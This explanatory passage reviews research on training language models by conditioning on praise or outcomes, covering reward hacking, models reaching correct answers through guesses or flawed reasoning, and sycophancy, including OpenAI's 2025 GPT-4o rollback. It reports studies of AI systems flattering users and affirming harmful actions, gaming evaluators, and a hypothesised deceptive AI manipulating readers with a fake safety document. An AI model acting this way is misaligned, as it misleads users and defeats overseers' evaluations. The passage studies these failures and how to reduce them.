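*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a more powerful language model that predicts text by modelling the world that produces it. Given an outcome, such a model infers what probably caused it. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. A request for an exceptionally strong chess game would have implied brilliant human players in 1990, but by 2022 it implied a computer.

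They worry most about requests for work that people are very unlikely to produce, such as a complete solution to AI safety. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to a deceptive AI that would publish such a document to manipulate its readers, and a 0.1% chance to human researchers producing a real one. Given that the document exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is 0.01 / 0.011, or 91%. For an easier result that people had a 20% chance of producing, that probability would be about 5%.

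Adding reassuring details to the request may not help, because a sufficiently capable AI could fake them too. Hubinger and colleagues see one advantage of decision transformers in that the user can ask for a moderate reward, although a careless user can also ask for far too much.

The argument applies only if the model really works as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to establish, especially after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

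They still recommend conditioning on good circumstances for some purposes, such as predicting what safety researchers would write if they had more time. When the model's probability that a malicious superintelligent AI already exists is well below 50%, they expect this to be better than just hoping for those circumstances. The predicted researchers only have to work out what to do, and people in the real world can then do it. This works for results that do not depend on the imagined circumstances, such as a correct proof. Directions to buried treasure would be useful only if the treasure were also in our world.

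## Conditioning a language model on praise

Text should be an easy case for outcome conditioning. Adding a word to a text involves no chance, so M is 1 in Russo's bound on the effect of an imperfect fit, √(MΔ / 2). If Δ, the extra prediction error per text, is 0.02, the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal rate. In a task that depends heavily on luck, M might be 5, and the same error would allow a difference of about 22 points.

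Luck remains in how the finished text is judged. An automatic grader, for instance, may praise a text on one reading and criticise it on the next. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts and the grader is never wrong, one round of ideal conditioning on praise raises that rate to 100%. If the grader is wrong 10% of the time, the rate rises only to 79%, and if it is wrong 30% of the time, to 50%. Random errors like these slow the improvement but don't reverse it, as long as the grader praises correct answers more often than wrong ones.

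A user's praise depends on hidden information as well as noise. The same explanation may please an expert and confuse a beginner, and the log may not record which of them was reading. If the model can search the web or run a program, the output is added to the text, which brings chance back into the transitions, and M can exceed 1 again.

A model can also guess. The right answer to a question is fixed, so a text that ends in "C" will always succeed if C is right. But a model that doesn't know the answer picks C by chance, as the uninformed player picks a box. Training on the lucky text can teach the model the answer to that question, but it carries over to other questions only the habit of choosing a letter and writing a justification for it.

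### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues use a written comment as the conditioning input. Let x be the instruction, o the response and c⁺ a favourable comment. Their ideal policy is

π(o | x, c⁺) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p_env(c⁺ | x, o),

where π_ref is the reference model, which wrote the training responses, and p_env is the probability that the evaluator makes that comment about that response. This is the reweighting formula with π_ref as the behaviour policy.

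Suppose the reference model gives a careful correct solution 20% of the time, a sketchy correct one 10% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. The evaluator praises these 90%, 60% and 10% of the time. Multiplying each response's frequency by its praise rate gives 0.18, 0.06 and 0.07. Dividing by their sum shows that a policy conditioned on praise gives these responses 58%, 19% and 23% of the time. The share of correct responses rises from 30% to 77%.

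A program can't sample from this policy directly, because the evaluator comments only on finished responses and gives no help with choosing the first word. Luo and colleagues therefore train a model to approximate it, in two stages:

1. **Offline.** The reference model writes eight responses to each problem. The program drops problems where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, then picks one right and one wrong response from each of the others. An evaluator comments on both. The model trains to produce each response when it sees the problem with that comment placed in front.
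2. **Online.** The program draws a favourable comment from a pool, and the model writes four responses to each problem with that comment in front. The evaluator comments on the new responses, and the model trains on them together with the comments they actually received.

Because of the new comments, a response that was conditioned on praise but received criticism becomes an example of a criticized response. In the example above, a second round under the same favourable comment would raise the share of careful solutions to 79% and cut the share of wrong ones to 3%.

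### Results on mathematics and general reasoning

These experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-base, a small open model from 2024. It was trained on Big-Math, a collection of 251,000 math problems, and separately on WebInstruct, which covers many subjects. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, was the evaluator.

The comparison included rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct responses and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard online method. GRPO samples several responses to the same problem, scores them and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The scores here also came from GPT-5-nano. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

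| Training | Mathematics, five tests | General reasoning, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

After offline training, the feedback-conditional policy did slightly worse than plain filtering. Most of its gain in mathematics came from the online stage, which brought it level with GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead over GRPO means little, because two of the five mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, and one extra correct answer on either moves the average by 0.67 points. The training settings made a larger difference. The version that scored 38.7% made four updates for each batch of new responses, while a version with one update per batch scored 35.3%.

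Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model responds to the comment at all. They ran it with different comments on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the untrained model scores 63.8%.

| Comment in front of the problem | Accuracy | Responses containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear, concise, correct | 68.5% | 23% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74% |
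| Incoherent, incomplete, unclear | 17.1% | 56% |

The comment affects accuracy, whereas a model of the same size with ordinary instruction training scored between 76% and 78% on the same test whatever the comment. Asking for bad work lowered accuracy by 47 points compared with the untrained model, but asking for good work raised it by only 5. The policy is also far from consistent, meaning that it often fails to produce the outcome it is conditioned on. Three of the four comments call for a correct answer, and accuracy under them ranges from 54% to 69%.

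### What the evaluator knew

Luo and colleagues write that their method works "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering", but their experiments used some of each. GPT-5-nano judged correctness using the reference answer in its prompt. For the offline stage, they selected responses by whether they were correct. GPT-5-nano also gave numerical scores along with its comments, and they used these scores to build the pool of favourable comments.

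Selecting one right and one wrong response per problem may matter a good deal. Suppose the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, and the evaluator praises 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones. Without selection, 56% of the praised responses would be right, compared with 90% when there are equal numbers of right and wrong responses.

A model would probably learn less from real users' comments than from the ones GPT-5-nano wrote while imitating a casual user. With those comments, accuracy in mathematics was 32.8%, only slightly below the 35.3% reached when GPT-5-nano imitated a professional reviewer. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in a single reply, with the reference answer in view, and one of its sample user comments mentions that the answer matches the number the user was expecting. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer.

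### Does it avoid reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Luo and colleagues say their method avoids this. As evidence, they report that GPT-5-nano's scores rose sharply at first under both their method and GRPO, then climbed higher under GRPO, although the two models were about equally accurate.

This pattern has at least two possible explanations. GRPO may have learned to raise GPT-5-nano's scores in ways unrelated to quality. Or it may have learned to explain its answers better, since the scores also reflected rigour, completeness and clarity. Telling these apart would require judging the responses independently of GPT-5-nano, which the experiment did not do. The feedback-conditional policy's lower scores show that it optimised them less, but not that GRPO exploited the evaluator or that the feedback-conditional policy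 can't.

The theory gives little reason to expect immunity. Luo and colleagues prove that their ideal policy maximises

average of log p_env(c⁺ | x, o) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so the probability of praise acts as a reward, and the second term keeps the policy close to the reference model. That limit applies to a single round. Online training starts each round from the latest policy, so the changes add up. If some quirk of the evaluator doubles a response's chance of praise, ideal conditioning doubles its odds in every round, and after five rounds they are 32 times as high as they were.

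Russo shows that when a program imitates only successes and collects new trajectories after every update, each update points in the same direction as one from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that increases the expected reward directly. The feedback-conditional policy also trains on criticised responses, so this result doesn't apply to it exactly.

### When praise for concision shortened the answers

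In Luo and colleagues' experiments, some favourable comments disrupted training. These comments praised responses for being concise, and when the pool included them, responses shrank during online training and the training loss became unstable. After the researchers removed every comment about length, responses grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

They suggest a feedback loop in which the model writes a short response, the evaluator labels it concise, and training on that pair makes the next responses under the same request even shorter. They consider this explanation likely but did not test it separately.

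The reweighting formula shows how quickly such a loop could shorten responses. Suppose short responses earn praise for concision 60% of the time and long ones 20% of the time. Each round then triples the odds of a short response, so a share of 20% becomes 43%, then 69%, then 87%. Responses would keep shrinking after that only if the evaluator still praised the shortest ones most often. If it called every response under 300 words concise, the pressure to shorten them would stop at that length. An engineer could check this in advance by asking the evaluator to comment on the same solution cut to several lengths.

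The remedy was a data filter, and it has a cost, because it removes a distinction that many users care about.

### How many correct answers are guesses

Fine-tuning a model on its correct answers also trains it on its lucky guesses, which can be a large share of those answers. If a model knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it gets 30% right by knowledge and a quarter of the remaining 70%, or 17.5%, by luck. Guesses then make up 17.5 / 47.5 = 37% of its correct answers.

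Dropping questions that the model always gets right makes this worse. In the example, all eight responses to a known question are right, so the rule from Luo and colleagues' offline stage would discard it. About 90% of the questions where the model guesses would get a mix of right and wrong responses and stay in. Every correct response in the training data would then be a guess. GRPO has the same problem, because a group of responses with equal scores has no above-average response to learn from. The effect is smaller for questions with free-form answers, like those in WebInstruct, because a guess is rarely right.

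Praise for concision also favours guesses. If 90% of guessed answers are concise but only 30% of reasoned ones are, guesses make up 64% of the answers that are both correct and concise.

*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model answering a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model chose the correct option but thought one pair attracts, even though the picture shows two south poles facing each other. A reward for the final answer alone would reinforce the mistake. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that the model could learn to pick the right letter without mastering the clinical reasoning.

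For multiple-choice data, a simple precaution is to ask each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and keep it only if the model is right every time. If the guesses are independent, this reduces the share of kept answers that are guesses from 37% to about 3.5%. It also keeps mostly easy questions, so the model has less to learn.

### Correct answers that the reasoning does not support

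Flawed reasoning can lead to the right answer even when that answer is hard to guess. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct answers from a small model trained on final answers alone. They sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another was numerical coincidence, such as "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In 21 cases, which they call miracle steps, the correct result appeared suddenly after steps that did not lead to it.

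Chance explains few of the miracle steps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the test, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. On one test, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many answers during its original training, though they note that the evidence is correlational.

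Unlike a lucky guess, a remembered answer is one the model can produce again. Conditioning on success therefore works when the model sees the same problem again, but fails on a new problem because the model has no answer to remember.

Larger models had the same flaws in 2025. On 32 selected questions, GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did in 12 of its 25. These rates are not typical, because Mang and colleagues chose questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning.

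### Whether training on outcomes reduces flawed reasoning

A theorem and some of the data suggest that rewarding final answers makes reasoning sounder. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, consider a question on which a share p of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α and flawed ones with probability β. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, so

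- a sound attempt beats the average by (1 − p)(α − β)
- a flawed attempt falls short of it by p(α − β).

If α is greater than β, GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more likely. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts at a question and always gets those right. In the rest, it picks one of four options at random. Guesses make up 37% of its correct answers. That share falls to 13% after one round of ideal success conditioning and to 3.5% after two.

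Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model as it trained. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. They also gave the model up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after training. The untrained model caught up when only final answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead on both the 2024 and 2025 competition tests when the reasoning also had to be sound. Final answers are a weak test with so many attempts, since 1,024 random guesses at a number from 0 to 999 have a 64% chance of including the right one.

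Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging measurements in *FAPO*. They found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the correct answers of three models. When they then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed near 30%. If accuracy rose from 40% to 70% with that share fixed at 30%, correct answers with sound reasoning would rise from 28% to 49% of all answers, and those with flawed reasoning from 12% to 21%.

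In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two are nearly equal throughout, the answer was determined before the reasoning began. Training on outcomes reduced the reasoning's influence in 19 of 40 puzzle tasks. In 17 of the 40, it made the answer harder for a second model to work out from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. These results are not quite evidence of luck, since a model may work out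 an answer soundly without writing the steps down.

Wen's and Ding's results may differ partly because the two studies used different language models as judges to detect flaws. Ding and colleagues found that many such judges flag trivial issues, like an unsimplified fraction. The models also differed in size.

The theorem's conditions offer another explanation. The theorem requires the model to make some sound attempts at each question. If a model can only guess, all its correct answers are guesses, and rewarding them reinforces guessing. The theorem also requires sound attempts to succeed more often than flawed ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it remembers an answer and gives an invalid derivation, but only 70% of the time when it works the problem out. Rewarding outcomes then favours the invalid derivation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce bad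 reasoning in such cases. Outcome training therefore probably helps most on problems that the model has never seen before but can sometimes solve properly.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Ding and colleagues train a second model to find the first error in a solution, and use it to lower the reward for correct answers with flawed reasoning. A sound correct answer gets 1, a flawed correct answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. When the model is weak, a group of ten attempts might have two sound, two flawed and six wrong answers. The average reward is then −0.4, so the flawed answers score above average and GRPO reinforces them. Once the model improves to six sound, two flawed and two wrong, the average is 0.4, so the flawed answers score below average and GRPO discourages them. Flawed answers can therefore help a weak model start learning without being reinforced later. The method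 improved accuracy and reduced the share of flawed reasoning, and added less than 20% to training time.

Mang and colleagues score each solution against a list of criteria written for that problem. Training on these scores instead of final answers reduced the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems from a 2024 competition that had at least one sound and correct solution rose from 27% to 63%. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the criteria and judged the final solutions, but a comparison with human judgements showed no bias towards the new method.

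Rewards for reasoning can go wrong in the same way as praise for concision. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model wrote only high-confidence steps and skipped the rest. Yu and colleagues' measure of influence has a similar weakness. They found that adding it to the reward improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy, but *CRoS* (2026) reports that training with it shortened the reasoning to an average of 316 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,890 under outcome rewards. A model can score well on this measure by fitting the essential content into a short text, because any cut then removes something that matters.

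Verbal feedback could help with lucky answers, because an evaluator can call an answer correct but its reasoning weak. In the four-option example, suppose the evaluator calls the reasoning rigorous for 90% of the known answers and, by mistake, for 20% of the lucky guesses. Requesting "correct and rigorous" answers then reduces the share of guesses from 37% to 11%. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-nano commented on rigour, but the researchers measured only final accuracy, so we don't know whether their policy reasons more soundly than one trained on outcomes.

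### Later training on verbal feedback

Work in 2026 has mostly used feedback differently. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the difference as one between a goal and a state. A feedback-conditional policy receives the comment it should try to earn, whereas a model in the newer methods receives a comment on an attempt it has already made and uses it to do better.

*MulFeRL* (2026) applies this to failed attempts. When all of a model's responses to a problem are wrong, they get the same score, so GRPO gives the model no training signal, but a comment can still identify the error.

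In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model called DITTO to imitate how people behave, for example as students, users or fictional characters. The model writes a response, a judge scores and criticises it, and the model writes a second response given the criticism. GRPO trains the model on both responses, using the judge's score for each. After training, the model works without feedback. Across ten tasks, DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO alone and 0.533 for the untrained model, and it beat GRPO on eight of the ten. Language models judge some of these tasks, so part of the gain may come from learning to write responses that such judges score highly.

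Sun and colleagues keep the numerical scores that Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid. A second response also gets its own score, so a favourable comment on the first doesn't make the second a success, though a lenient judge can still reward both responses.

None of these papers repeats Luo and colleagues' experiment, and nobody else seems to have independently replicated it yet. Tayal and colleagues nonetheless treat feedback conditioning as an established branch of the field in their September 2026 survey. The evidence that a model can match GRPO by conditioning on praise therefore still comes from one group, one small model and one simulated evaluator with access to the answers.

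## Separating what evaluators value from what accompanies praise

The evaluator in Luo and colleagues' experiments had access to the correct answers. Most evaluators do not, and their praise depends partly on features that have little to do with quality. A model conditioned on praise learns those features too, because the reweighting formula depends on how often an answer was praised, regardless of why.

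A feature can accompany praise for at least three reasons other than quality:

- **Chance.** A rater happened to be in a generous mood on the day they read the answers with bullet points.
- **A shared cause.** Easy questions tend to get short answers, and they also tend to get praise because the answers are usually right. Short answers then receive more praise on average even if no rater cares about length.
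- **Unendorsed appeal.** Flattery and unearned confidence really do make people praise an answer, but the same people would not endorse them on reflection.

This division is a tool for analysis, not an established classification, and one feature can belong to several groups. It is useful because the common remedies address different groups.

| Why the feature accompanies praise | Averaging over raters | Editing or matching answers |
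|---|---|---|
| Chance | removes the link | helps only with many ratings |
| Shared cause | leaves it | removes the link |
| Unendorsed appeal | leaves it | confirms that the feature causes praise |

To find out why a feature goes with praise, an engineer can first have new raters judge the same answers. If the link disappears, it was due to chance. If it remains, the engineer can change only that feature and collect new ratings. If the ratings stay the same, something else was causing both the feature and the praise. If they change, the feature causes praise, and someone has to decide whether it should.

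### What more raters can fix

Ratings vary a good deal from person to person. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop through a chatbot and rate the service from 1 to 5. Half of them used a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers that evaluators prefer. The ratings from this half averaged 3.74, with a standard deviation of 0.94. A single rating is therefore a poor guide to the average, but the average of all 100 had a standard error of only about 0.09.

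The average rating was precise but misleading. The customers' average utility was −0.16, on a scale where buying nothing counts as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. They could not see the products' features themselves, and the chatbot had learned in training to make products sound better than they were. A thousand more ratings would have made the average more precise without correcting this error, because those customers would have been misled in the same way.

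Averaging removes the quirks of individual raters. If one rater likes bullet points and another dislikes them, the two preferences roughly cancel, but a preference that most raters share remains. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) attributes a systematic tilt in a learned reward to the people who gave the feedback. If those people tend to favour agreement, the reward will tend to be higher for responses that agree.

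### When something else causes both

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model gives short answers to 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. Raters praise 90% of the answers to easy questions and 50% of the answers to hard ones, whatever their length. Raters therefore praise 82% of short answers and 58% of long ones, even though shortening an answer would not change its rating.

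A policy that is given the question can avoid this mistake, because the reweighting formula compares only answers to the same question. A reward model is a network that learns from evaluators' choices between answers and then scores new ones. It can also avoid the mistake if each choice is between two answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty then cannot explain why evaluators chose one over the other.

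However, the shared cause may lie with the writer instead of the question. A careful writer may give answers that are both longer and more accurate. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both quality and length. An ordinary reward model given only a noisy measure of quality gives length a positive weight, so padding an answer raises its score. A model that adjusts statistically for the relationship between length and quality gives length a weight of about zero, which is correct because length had no effect on preference in the simulation.

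In real data, the right answer isn't known in advance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports three rank correlations between length and reward, ranging from 0.27 to 0.37. A correction raised the highest to 0.44 and made no clear difference to the other two. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

One way to separate what evaluators value from what accompanies praise is to compare answers of equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does this by regression. On pairs of moral scenarios, each extra token raised the log-odds that a reward model preferred a scenario by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens would multiply the odds by about two to four. The models' accuracy at equal length was still within 0.03 of their raw accuracy, because the better and worse scenarios were about equally long. Testing on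 pairs balanced for length can therefore hide a strong length bias.

Another way is to look for pairs where style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length will score the wrong response higher in these pairs.

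Editing answers gives the clearest evidence of what evaluators value. Cutting an answer to half its length while keeping its content is an intervention that leaves the question and the writer unchanged, whereas comparing the long and short answers already in a log only conditions on length.

### Flattery works

Suppose a model gives a correct answer 60% of the time and a flattering wrong one 40% of the time. Evaluators praise the correct answer 70% of the time and the flattering one 90% of the time. Praised correct answers then make up 42% of all answers and praised flattering ones 36%, so a policy conditioned on praise gives the correct answer only 54% of the time. The correct answer is still more common, so an engineer who checked only that would miss the drop from 60%.

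In a second round, multiplying by the praise rates again gives 0.294 for the correct answer and 0.324 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer leads by 52% to 48%. After ten rounds, the model gives the correct answer only 11% of the time.

Requiring praise from two independent raters has the same effect as two rounds, since the correct answer passes 49% of the time and the flattering one 81%. Ranking answers by their average rating is even worse. With one rater per answer, the flattering answer beats the correct one 27% of the time, loses 7% and otherwise ties, while with 100 raters it almost always wins.

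Editing answers to see what changes the praise cannot show what evaluators want a model to learn either. If an engineer adds flattery to an answer and changes nothing else, praise goes up. This correctly shows that flattery is a cause of praise, but not whether the evaluator would want a model to learn it.

Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for how much optimisation amplifies agreement with a user's false belief, which is one form of sycophancy. Let p be the share of the original model's responses that agree, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. The share rises by

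p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} over agreeing and correcting responses, r is the reward, and Z is the average over all responses. In the flattery example, the reward is the logarithm of the praise rate. With β = 1, the increase is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.78 = 0.06, which takes the wrong answer from 40% to 46%. Setting β to 2 gives the same result as conditioning twice.

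The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is already confident. If the flattering answer starts with a probability of 1%, one round raises it only to 1.3%. The increases still accumulate over repeated rounds, and the flattering answer overtakes the correct one in round 19.

Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 4. Agreement has the lower average reward. If 40% of responses agree at first, gentle optimisation with β = 0.1 reduces that share to 39%, but β = 1 raises it to 61% because the rare high scores outweigh the low average, as with the casino's wager. A test after light training may therefore not predict the result of heavier training.

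Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement from increasing. In the flattery example, this change is a penalty of log(0.9 / 0.7) = 0.25 on the flattering answer, which keeps the split at 60 to 40. To apply it, the engineer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the penalty does not reduce any sycophancy the model started with.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

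In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode does not measure the effect of the votes alone.

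The release process shows why averaging doesn't protect against this. OpenAI had tested the new model with a small share of users, whose votes and usage suggested that they liked it. Its other automatic tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

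Later experiments support the idea that people reward sycophancy even when it does harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. The study's 2025 preprint reports that sycophantic models also increased users' trust in them. Such users would vote for the model that had given them worse advice.

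### How much of the flattery comes from praise

A conditioned model may flatter because flattery earned praise or because the starting model already flattered. Recent measurements suggest that the starting model often matters more, though many researchers have blamed the praise.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with three to eight billion parameters after each stage of training. The main stages were pre-training on general text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences between answers. Running three sycophancy tests on each model gave nine comparisons. After fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

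On a test of flattering and overly supportive advice, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pre-training and between 75% and 84% after fine-tuning. The example answers may reflect earlier approval, since somebody chose them as good. After preference training, OLMo 3 went through a stage that rewarded answers a program could check, and its agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during that stage. Rewarding correctness on some questions therefore does not necessarily make a model less agreeable on others.

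These results do not contradict OpenAI's account, because the open models trained on published preference data, whereas OpenAI added votes from people using the product.

Other studies disagree about when in training sycophancy begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. After pre-training, every model already tended to agree with a claim in the question, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objected was largely absent until later training. But *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds both behaviours before post-training (the stages after pre-training) in most of the 29 model families it covers. By one of its measures, post-training changed the amount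 of yielding by a median of 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Part of the disagreement may come from instruction data that developers now mix into the later parts of pre-training. In one OLMo 3 model, yielding rose sharply when developers added such data. Yao and colleagues also point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its own answer's lead. Later training often increases that lead, so a model may change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

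Engineers should measure sycophancy before training on praise, because cleaning the feedback will not be enough if the starting model already flatters.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer models are not always less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average scores for Google's Gemini models of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher is more sycophantic.

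Long conversations expose much more of the problem than short ones. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a persistent, mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. A conversation counted as collapsed when the tested model asserted the user's false premise or stereotype as its own view. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that collapsed.

| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
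|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

For each model, the false-premise figures include two to eight conversations in which the model did not have the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own score. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

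How models rank on sycophancy depends heavily on the kind of pressure users apply. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without a single line of pushback. GPT-5 mini's moral verdicts moved by 38 percentage points when a user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when a user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22, and Claude Opus 5's moral verdicts did not move at all. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

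A model that changes its answer is not always being sycophantic. When challenged on arithmetic problems, one model redid its work and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Measuring only how often models change their answers would not distinguish these cases.

### Training a reward model on edited answers

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a condition called counterfactual invariance to define what it means for a reward model to ignore a feature. A reward model is invariant to length, for example, if it would give an answer the same score at any other length. The engineer must name the feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

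Long lists of possible features make naming them all impractical. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five aspects of style alone, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore name the features that should count and leave the rest unnamed. Their method, Crome, adds two sorts of artificial example to an existing set of preferences between answers:

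1. **Edits that change quality.** A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, with as few other changes as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
2. **Ties on an unrelated question.** The program attaches both answers to a question that neither of them addresses, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

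The ties are meant to keep the reward model from rewarding features that only accompany quality. Suppose making an explanation clearer also makes it longer. Examples that rank the clearer answer higher could teach the model to reward length. When the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, neither is more useful than the other, so the pair is labeled a tie and the model learns that extra length has no value by itself.

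Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs each ranked correctly. All three used a nine-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
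| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Most of the gain is in safety and reasoning. On hard chat, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons, which covered three base models and two ways of training each. But it ranked answers more accurately than RRM after 21 of 23 changes that kept the meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

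Each reward model also picked the best of 32 answers. A language model acting as judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the standard model's 22%; the rest were ties. No human judged these choices, so the results may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

Crome assumes that true quality depends only on the listed features, that the list is right, and that the rewriting changes little else. These assumptions are most doubtful for unendorsed appeal. If the language model lists "supportive tone" as a quality, Crome will train the reward model to reward support, including support for a bad plan. The original preferences also stay in the training data with their labels unchanged, including any that favour flattery. Crome can counteract flattery only if a person or model has already classified it as separate from quality.

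### Removing one bias can strengthen another

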